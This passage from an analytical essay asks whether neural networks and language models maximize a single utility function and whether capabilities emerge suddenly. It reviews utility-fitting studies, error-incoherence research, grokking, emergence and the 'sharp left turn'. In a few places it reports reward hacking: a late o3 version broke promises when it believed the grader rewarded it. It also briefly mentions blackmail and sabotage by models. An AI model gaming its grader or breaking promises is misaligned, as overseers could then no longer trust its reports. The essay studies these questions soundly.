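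Mazeika and colleagues also checked for signs of expected utility. They compared the utility a model assigned to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap shrank as models improved, including when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. Models also answered open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is probably far above chance, but the utilities failed to predict a large minority of the answers.

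This is good evidence that larger models answer such questions in an orderly way, and against the view that a network's preferences are disordered. It is much weaker evidence that the models meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" can't reveal a pair of outcomes that the model doesn't rank, even as equal. To find such a pair, they would have to add a dollar to one of two evenly matched outcomes and see whether the choice shifts. Every question also offered exactly two outcomes, so the test couldn't detect decoy effects.

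The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate from many choices between saving different numbers of people from terminal illness. In an online discussion, one critic reran parts of the experiment and argued that a model might interpret the question as asking which news it would rather hear. When the critic reworded the options to say that saving one group meant the other would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

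The critic had at first found that the models ranked money above lives on one question. The paper's first author replied that they rarely did so and that the original wording was deliberate. But the author agreed that the models contain no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. On this view, the value a model assigns to an outcome depends on how much it can reason before answering.

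The paper has mixed evidence on whether context changes a model's preferences. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. Yet the researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B imitate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and it produced a different set of policy preferences for each. The weights stayed the same, and only a few words about who was speaking changed. This fits the PDP idea that context helps to form goals, although a model could imitate many people and still have preferences of its own, as an actor does.

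Training can also replace one preference ranking with another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, without changing its architecture. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of its free-form answers that maximized its fitted utilities fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

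### Systematic and random errors

A fitted utility function describes a model's typical choices and treats the rest as noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the noise. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. To find out, they split a model's error in two:

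error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, where total error is squared bias plus variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias. Its variance is 4, and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half averages 12, so its squared bias and variance are both 4 and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

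The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family the same science, general knowledge and safety questions about 30 times each, and had them repeat programming tasks as often. In every setting, variance made up more of the error on questions and tasks that took longer reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

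The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to carry out a long series of steps towards it.

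Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but didn't change the bias. An agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one. The researchers therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues an unintended goal.

The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when a model hardly ever fails. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The critique also rejects the paper's argument that optimizers are vanishingly rare among all possible dynamical systems. It replies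 that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces them because developers select for them.

One co-author replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The conference's listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the original abstract, which uses "incoherence" where the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, stood by the general approach and said he trusts measured trends in errors more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. He also thought a system with the tiny bias in RobertM's example would be much better to have.

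*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the trend but argues that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the data seriously but denies that organizations should therefore worry more about accidents than about misaligned goals.

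Another problem is that the measure compares answers with the testers' target, while a maximizer is consistent in pursuing its own aim. A thief who robs a different shop every night behaves unpredictably but always has the same purpose. Someone who takes the same wrong turning every morning behaves consistently, but getting lost isn't their aim. The study therefore mainly shows how reliably models carry out long tasks. That still matters, because an agent that can't carry out a long plan can't do much to achieve any goal.

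Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the objectives in their tasks were accurate. Where an objective is wrong, they expect the mismatch to account for most of the errors as models become more capable. The late version of o3 may be an example, since it usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

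### Measuring goal-directedness

Given Shah's objection, a useful measure has to do more than find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed asking whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed set of responses to inputs does. We can explain a thermostat without a goal, but probably not a system that finds its way round new obstacles to the same place.

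In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure a similar idea: how much better a utility function predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. The prediction assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, much as better states are in a Boltzmann machine. If a system chooses between two actions and picks the one with higher utility 90 per cent of the time, knowing the utility function improves prediction by 0.53 bits per choice, out of a possible 1. If the system chooses at random, the improvement is zero. But a utility function that ranks whole histories would predict any fixed behaviour perfectly, so the measure is informative only if the researcher limits which functions to consider.

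In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how fully language models use their abilities when given a goal. A model might measure objects carefully when that is the whole task but guess their sizes when measuring is one step in building something. The researchers estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks like this and compared them with its performance on the larger one. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and the shortfall was fairly stable from task to task. Encouraging them made only a moderate difference. The study measured commitment to goals that a user supplies, so it doesn't show whether the models have goals of their own.

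Newer work borrows economists' method of inferring preferences from choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the weights on each kind of mistake that best explain its decisions. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever the chance of a disease exceeds 20 per cent, it acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. If no single set of weights explains its decisions, it isn't pursuing one goal consistently. The method separates beliefs from values, so a model that only misjudges a probability doesn't count as having strange preferences.

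*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing models against conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A program can generate thousands of questions for a model, whereas people tire after a few dozen, and no one needs to know the right answers. Many of the tests measure how badly a set of choices breaks the conditions, which is more useful than a pass or fail. The paper warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

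Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge agency by a different standard. In *Transforming Agency*, they argue that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they don't generate their own norms or goals. Even if that is correct, a system can still pursue a goal from its training or its user well enough to be dangerous.

### Which claim the evidence bears on

People who say that trained networks maximize utility may be making any of five claims.

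| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some utility function fits everything a system does. | This is true of every system, so it predicts nothing. |
| Capable systems must meet the theorem's four conditions. | The theorems don't show this, though avoidable losses create some pressure towards consistency. |
| One utility function fits a model's stated preferences in a given setting. | Mazeika and colleagues found a good fit for larger models, with no test for gaps. |
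| The same function fits in every setting. | Imitated politicians, reworded questions and framing effects all count against this. |
| A model reliably acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. | The fitted utilities predicted most free answers by the largest models. Hägele and colleagues found that models become less consistent over long tasks. |

The connectionist counterargument disputes the claim that a network maximizes one utility function across every setting, and the evidence favours it most on that point. It gives no reason to expect disordered preferences within a single setting, and Mazeika and colleagues found little disorder there. The evidence about o3 is harder to interpret, because siding with the grader across many coding tasks is a step towards a single aim, but only within one kind of work.

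A stronger test would fit a model's utilities for a set of outcomes under one prompt, then give the model long tasks in several roles where its actions could bring about those outcomes. If the original utilities predicted its actions in every role, a single utility function would be the best description of the model. If each role required a new set of utilities, the model would be closer to the PDP account, in which each context helps form the ranking of outcomes.

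## Gradual learning and sudden changes in ability

Even if a model's utilities predicted its actions in every role, its successor could act quite differently. How much we can learn about the next model by testing this one depends partly on whether networks change gradually. A change can be sudden in three ways. A network may go abruptly from indecision to an answer as it settles, it may gain an ability abruptly during training, or a large model may do something that a smaller model of the same design can't do at all. Smolensky discussed sudden decisions in 1986, and McClelland discussed sudden progress in learning in 1989. Jumps between models of different sizes became a topic of discussion only in the 2020s, when companies began to build the same kind of language model in several sizes.

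### Freezing on an answer

Smolensky compares the cooling of a harmony network to a liquid turning into a crystal. While hot, the network holds shifting pieces of several possible answers. As it cools, more units stop flipping, until it holds a single answer. He wanted to know whether there is a freezing point between these two states.

He studied a simple decision. The environment is always in state A or state B, equally often, and every feature has one value in A and the opposite value in B. The network then has to settle on one with no input. At high temperatures, it produces mixtures of A and B that never occur in its environment. At low temperatures, it is almost always in pure A or pure B, apart from brief intrusions of one or two features from the other state. The change happens over a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the network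 settles into one state even though its input and weights favour neither. The students who reached confident verdicts on an evenly balanced libel case did something similar.

Strictly speaking, a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall condition, requires infinitely many units. In a finite network the change is only steep, and it gets steeper as the network grows. Suppose a network of N on-off units has one ordered state with a goodness of N, and each of its other 2^N − 1 states has a goodness of 0. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(G/T), where G is its goodness and T is the temperature. The network is therefore usually in the ordered state at low temperatures, but at high temperatures it is usually in a disordered state because there are so many of them. With 10 units, cooling from T = 1.6 to T = 1.3 raises the time spent in the ordered state from 34 to 68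 per cent. With 100 units, the same cooling raises it from 0.1 to 99.95 per cent.

The network that solved circuit problems also seemed to freeze. Smolensky looked for the freezing point with a quantity that physicists call the specific heat:

C = (⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²) / T²

The angle brackets stand for averages over the states the network visits, so C measures how much its harmony varies. If T is 1 and the network spends half its time at a harmony of 0 and half at 10, C is 50 − 25 = 25. If it stays at 10, C is 0. In the circuit network, C peaked clearly just as the network settled on answers for the total resistance and the current. It settled on the two voltages later. Someone working through the problem one law at a time would reach the answers in the same order, but no rule in the network specifies that order. The facts given in the question stay fixed, so the variables most closely tied to them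 become steady first.

Smolensky found it tempting to link freezing with the experience of scattered thoughts suddenly coming together. But he noted in a footnote that the network should cool slowly near its freezing point, because it can't easily undo a bad decision made there. A change that happens over a narrow range of temperatures may therefore take a long time. Freezing also doesn't give a network new abilities, since its weights stay the same. Nor does it describe how a chatbot decides. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they pick each word, but it normally stays fixed while they write.

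### Stages in children and in networks

Young children often say "came" correctly, later say "comed", and eventually go back to "came". Many psychologists thought this happened because the child had discovered a rule and applied it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, reproduced the pattern in a network without rules. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes they added 410 more, mostly regular, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. The network immediately began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had been getting right, and it recovered over the next 190 passes.

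Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the training schedule had caused the dip, since a sudden influx of regular verbs is bound to push the weights towards the regular ending. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the schedule by arguing that children learn a few common verbs first and then many others quickly, but Pinker and Prince found no such influx in children's vocabularies at the age when the errors begin.

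In *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, Plunkett examined many of the original network's limitations using a network with a hidden layer, varying how many verbs followed each pattern and how often each verb appeared. In 1991, Plunkett and Virginia Marchman reported that a network could still get individual verbs wrong for a while even when its vocabulary never changed, because similar verbs compete for the same weights. Steady learning can therefore make performance on single items fall and then rise, but the large dip in the original network came mostly from its data. An abrupt change in a language model could also come mostly from its data, since developers often change the mix of training material between stages.

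McClelland's 1989 model of the balance scale task avoids this objection because its mix of training problems stayed the same throughout. In this task, children see a beam with weights on pegs at each side and predict which side will go down. The psychologist Robert Siegler described their answers with four rules. Under Rule I, a child looks only at the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance from the centre, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both but has no consistent method when they conflict. Under Rule IV, the child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products. With three weights on the second peg at the left and two on the fourth peg at the right, the products are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down, whereas Rules I and II both predict the left.

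McClelland's network received weight and distance through separate hidden units, and it had less practice with problems where distance varied. Its answers fitted Rule I for a long time, then moved fairly quickly to Rule II and later to Rule III, although each training step changed the connection weights only slightly. *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) reports further simulations of this kind.

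Fast progress can still be continuous. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van Der Maas and Molenaar proposed tests for discontinuity based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how small, continuous changes can produce sudden jumps. One sign of a jump is that scores fall into two clusters with few in between. Another is hysteresis, in which a child who adopts a better strategy as problems get easier keeps using it for a while when the problems get harder again.

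Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated the balance-scale simulations and applied such tests. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that PDP networks could not reproduce the discontinuities that similar tests had detected in children. A second set of simulations suggested that the networks learned links between stimuli and responses rather than rules.

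In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) replied by reexamining the data from children. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas had earlier tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 and found that their scores fell into two clusters. They tested for hysteresis with nine problems in which both sides had the same number of weights and the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Seven children showed hysteresis. Another 26 switched to correct answers and kept giving them. Eleven more switched back at the same difference where they had first switched, as expected if they were simply more likely to notice large differences. In a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, nine children also switched and kept their new answer. So only about one child in ten showed hysteresis or a lasting jump, and some of the jumps probably had nothing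 to do with distance.

Schapiro and McClelland extended the 1989 network by adding random variation to its processing and letting it keep learning from its own answers during the test. The extended network produced two clusters of scores, hysteresis and sudden jumps, though a few children changed more than the network did. A system in which everything changes continuously can therefore pass several tests for discontinuity. The success doesn't establish that children learn this way, because Schapiro and McClelland already knew the children's results when they added these features.

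### Why small changes can produce a long wait

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) later worked out the mathematics of the whole course of learning in deep linear networks, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The units in such a network pass on their net input unchanged, with no threshold or sigmoid. Adding a hidden layer therefore doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns.

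Consider one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. The strength of the link from input to output, a, is the product of the two weights, and the data call for a strength of s. During training, each weight changes in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a. While both weights are tiny, neither can change much. Once one grows, the other grows faster. If the two weights are equal, a changes at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ sets the timescale. With s and τ both equal to 1, the rate is about 0.002 when a is 0.001 and 0.5 when a is 0.5, which is 250 times faster. Starting from a strength of a₀, the link's strength at time t is

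a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The table gives the times at which a link reaches 10 and 90 per cent of its final strength when τ is 1.

| Network | 10 per cent | 90 per cent | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, s = 1, a₀ = 0.001 | 2.35 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| Hidden layer, s = 1, a₀ = 0.000001 | 5.81 | 8.01 | 2.20 |
| Hidden layer, s = 0.1, a₀ = 0.001 | 11.99 | 33.96 | 21.97 |
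| No hidden layer, s = 1, a₀ = 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Making the starting strength a thousand times smaller lengthens the wait by about 3.5, but the rise still takes 2.20. A network without a hidden layer takes just as long to get from 10 to 90 per cent, but it learns fastest at the beginning. The deep network's progress looks sudden because it learns so little beforehand. In the balance-scale network, distance also had to act through a hidden layer with small starting weights, which probably explains why the network stayed at Rule I for so long.

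*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to how children learn about categories. Here s measures how strongly a group of things and a group of properties go together in the data. Whether something is an animal or a plant predicts many of its properties, so a deep network learns that distinction first. The distinction between birds and fish predicts fewer, so the network learns it later. Between these two stages, a network learning about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose begins to predict that the salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not how birds differ from fish. Children make similar mistakes, such as saying that worms have bones. Networks without a hidden layer provably never pass through such a phase.

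The solution assumes small starting weights and roughly uncorrelated inputs. When Saxe and colleagues trained a network with nonlinear units on the same task, it learned in much the same way, but they warned that the similarity was "likely to be problem dependent". Their result shows that a network can improve abruptly while its weights change in small steps, but it can't be used to predict when a language model will acquire a particular ability.

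### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported a more extreme delay in small networks trained on the kind of arithmetic people do with clocks, where 9 + 7 is 4. A network soon answered all the sums in its training set correctly but stayed close to chance for a long time on sums it had not seen. Then its accuracy on the new sums rose sharply. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

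*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to explain it. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network and found that it had learned to add with trigonometric identities, in effect treating numbers as angles. They then examined earlier versions of the network and found that this method had developed gradually during the plateau, while memorized answers still dominated the output. Accuracy jumped once the general method took over and the network lost its memorized answers.

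The general method may replace memorizing because of weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Memorizing and calculating both give correct answers on the training sums, but calculating can do so with smaller weights. Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorizing if it was trained further on too few examples, and that some networks would generalize late and only partly. Nobody had reported either effect before. They then observed both, which is good evidence for the explanation.

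It is less certain whether this applies to language models. Networks that grok go through a small set of examples many times, which is not how developers usually train language models on text, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings transfer. But language models also change sharply during training. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that, given the sequence A B C A B, looks back to the first A B and predicts C. In the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed in a short period between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text, but their overall error showed only a small bump. When the researchers changed the design so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, and models with a single layer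 gained an ability they otherwise never developed. So the formation of induction heads causes the improvement, and a smooth curve of average error can hide it.

### Jumps between models of different size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples from long-outdated models. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and versions of LaMDA until they reached 68 billion. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. A larger model, PaLM, later did better than chance without the major redesign they had suggested.

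*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only complete successes count, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
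|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while complete successes become eight times as common. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so the score on a 100-question test will probably be zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the jumps in ability became smooth curves. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original scoring. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities people had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable scoring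 rule.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that counting only exact matches as correct could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose steadily with size, while their scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

The jump also matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A program or a cyberattack plan with one fatal error in ten steps may be useless. A smooth measure of progress can make the jump easier to foresee, but only if someone has picked the right measure beforehand and knows the level at which the whole task succeeds.

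### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some abilities still jump suddenly when they are measured on a continuous scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who concluded that abilities appear when a model's error in predicting text falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains when continuous metrics are used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time.

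Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a sudden jump in ability comes from crossing a size threshold or from a lucky training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well, others failed, and few fell in between. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

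Suppose every run scores either 0 or 90, and making the model larger raises the share of successful runs from 40 to 60 per cent. The average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. Someone who trains one model at each size may well see a leap and conclude that the larger size made the ability possible, although the smaller model might have learned it from a different random start. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size, since highly successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

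They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a language model. They reset part of the upper layers of the half-billion-weight version and retrained 80 copies on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the material, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, they all scored about as well as guessing or better. The version with 1.5 billion weights always did so at 10 per cent. A model that scores near zero on a multiple-choice test isn't giving valid answers, so the experiment is mostly about learning a format rather than knowledge.

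In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They tested whether models from ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, could continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier. The probability of the correct word stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, so the scoring rule can't explain the jump.

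They then inserted the attention patterns of a few heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. This produced most of the ability. In a simpler artificial task, they nudged the attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. The network therefore seems to take so long because it has to discover which earlier items matter. Most of the saved versions were a thousand training steps apart, though, so a rise that looks instantaneous could have been steady over several hundred steps.

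*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, prompts or selection of questions is changed, and whether some internal mechanism forms. Even a real jump can be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a system that forecasts when an ability will arrive during a training run and gives a range of uncertainty. The researchers tested it for false alarms on 18 training runs in which they had made the ability impossible to learn, and it raised none. With so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

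Such forecasts are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in a finished model and then trace it back through earlier versions. They also describe a method by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who trained small models further on a particular task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. Snell and colleagues could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

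### A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort.

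Agents can now complete a large share of the kind of work at which they almost always failed thirteen months earlier. That is a very large practical change, but it isn't evidence that any particular ability appeared suddenly. The two scores belong to different models, and Anthropic's table includes others in between, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21 per cent. A project also counts as a success only if all of it is completed. If each project took twenty independent steps, an accuracy of 83 per cent per step would give the first score, 92 per cent would give about 21 per cent, and 96 per cent would give the latest score.

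Abrupt learning can also look gradual. If agents became able to do each kind of project suddenly, but at different times, their average performance across many kinds would still rise smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the smooth error curves of language models combine many small jumps in this way. Distinguishing gradual from abrupt learning would require separate results for each kind of project from many versions of one model, with partial credit for unfinished work.

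The index also can't show an agent's goals. A model whose goal is to help the client and one whose goal is to get a high score from a grader could both deliver an excellent animation or floor plan.

### Abilities that outrun values

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a danger he called the "sharp left turn". He expects the abilities of AI systems to start generalizing very widely at some point, while the good behaviour that developers have trained into them does not. One reason is that an agent with false beliefs about physics will see its machines fail in any environment and can correct those beliefs, but having the wrong aims doesn't make its machines fail, so only training pushes those aims back towards what people wanted. Soares's main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and the intelligence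 it produced also works for building rockets, but people invented contraception, which prevents them from passing on their genes.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the comparison is misleading. Evolution could shape only the brain's starting point and how it learns, while people acquire most of their values during their lives. AI training adjusts the network itself at every step. Pope also argues that human abilities increased rapidly because culture let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and that AI development has no equally large untapped source of progress.

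Gradual learning doesn't refute Soares, because the deep linear networks show that ability can jump even when each weight change is small, which may leave people no time to react. But a jump in ability isn't evidence that values will lag behind. The same small weight changes shape both ability and values, and a network could switch from memorizing approved answers to following a general principle as abruptly as other networks have learned to add.

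The formula for deep linear networks does suggest one way a gap could open without anything unusual happening. Suppose an ability helps with nearly every training task, so that s is 1, while the difference between what users want and what the grader rewards matters only occasionally, so that s is 0.1. By the table above, the network has 90 per cent of the ability at a time of 4.55, but only 10 per cent of the distinction at 11.99. Between those times, it is capable but has learned little of the distinction. If what users want and what the grader rewards never differ in training, s is zero and the network never learns the distinction, however long it trains. Something like this happened in the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Saxe and colleagues were writing about birds and fish, though, and applying their mathematics to values is only an analogy. A developer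 can make a rare distinction stronger by including more examples of it.

The findings on grokking offer some hope of detecting a sudden change early, because the general method grew inside the network well before its answers improved. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only after studying the finished network, and nobody has a comparable account of a language model's aims. Researchers can still test the behaviour of several saved versions of one model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. The gap in their honesty test was far larger in a late version than in an early one, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it grew steadily or all at once.

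## How a network represents values

To find out how an aim like the late o3's forms in a network, researchers need to know what a stored value would look like. The PDP volumes don't describe one, but *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, explains in detail how a network can store positions, words and facts about apes. We can infer what would follow if it stored values the same way.

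### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a screen. It could have one unit for each tiny patch of the screen. In coarse coding, each unit instead covers a large patch that overlaps many others, and it comes on when the dot is anywhere inside. A dot then activates many units, and only the combination shows where it is. The combination changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a patch. With larger patches the dot crosses more edges as it moves, so the network can locate it more precisely even though each unit is vaguer. For n circular patches of radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to

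n × r^(k − 1)

Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a flat screen and multiplies it by 32 in a space of six dimensions.

The scheme fails if many dots appear close together, because each patch then contains several of them. It also suits only tasks in which nearby dots need similar responses, because such dots activate nearly the same units.

We can infer that a network might handle requests this way, with units that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of danger, urgency or trust. No single unit would represent a rule against helping poisoners, but together the units could distinguish requests very finely. Requests that look alike but need opposite responses would be the hardest to tell apart. For example, a nurse might ask which dose of a drug is fatal in order to stay well below it, and that question might activate almost the same units as a poisoner's.

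Some distinctions depend on combinations of features, as in the exclusive-or problem, so Hinton and colleagues add units that respond to particular pairs. A privacy rule can have this form. If Anna and Ben may each see their own medical records but not each other's, the decision depends on the combination of who is asking and whose record it is. This suggests that a network could represent every relevant fact and still fail to act on the value because it lacks units for the right combinations.

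### Lessons that spread, and damage that doesn't erase

Under the delta rule, a lesson about one thing carries over to another to the extent that their patterns overlap, as with the chimpanzees and gorillas in the example about onions. Suppose two situations each activate ten units and have six of those units in common. A lesson that raises an output unit's net input by 1 in the first situation raises it by 0.6 in the second.

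A single training case doesn't determine which of its features matter, so the network associates what it learns with all of them until other cases correct this. This suggests that training a model not to blackmail people should also make it less likely to sabotage their work, if it represents the two situations with similar patterns. But the model will also associate what it learns with incidental features of the training examples, such as a chat format or the name "Claude". Varying those features across examples would help the model learn the value independently of them.

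The same overlap causes interference. Training a model to help security researchers could weaken its refusal to help attackers, because the two kinds of request are so similar.

A damaged network can produce a familiar but wrong pattern. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, using 20 hidden units that each helped to represent many words. The network was right 99.9 per cent of the time, but with one hidden unit removed it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. In 83 of these errors, it produced the exact meaning of another word, because the units for meanings reinforce one another and so tend to turn a faulty pattern into a familiar one. Some people with brain damage make a similar mistake, such as reading PEACH as "apricot".

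In another test, random changes to the connections cut the network's accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. It then relearned much faster than it had originally learned. The network also improved on words that the researchers left out of the retraining, because all the words used the same weights and retraining removed some of the noise from every weight.

If a network stored values this way, damage would usually weaken many of them slightly. Occasionally it might replace one value with another that is just as coherent. Retraining on some values could bring back others, including ones that developers had meant to remove.

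### An argument that such networks have no desires

If the weights that store a value also store everything else, it may be unclear what it means for the network to have that value. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, raised this problem for beliefs and thought it applied equally to desires. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs and desires as separate, meaningful states that cause what people do. If Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to see her assistant, either desire could take her to the office, and it makes sense to ask which one did.
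2. Some networks store many propositions in the same weights, so no part of the network stands for any one of them.
3. In such a network, it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an answer.
4. A theory of the mind built on such networks therefore contains nothing that we could identify with a belief or a desire.
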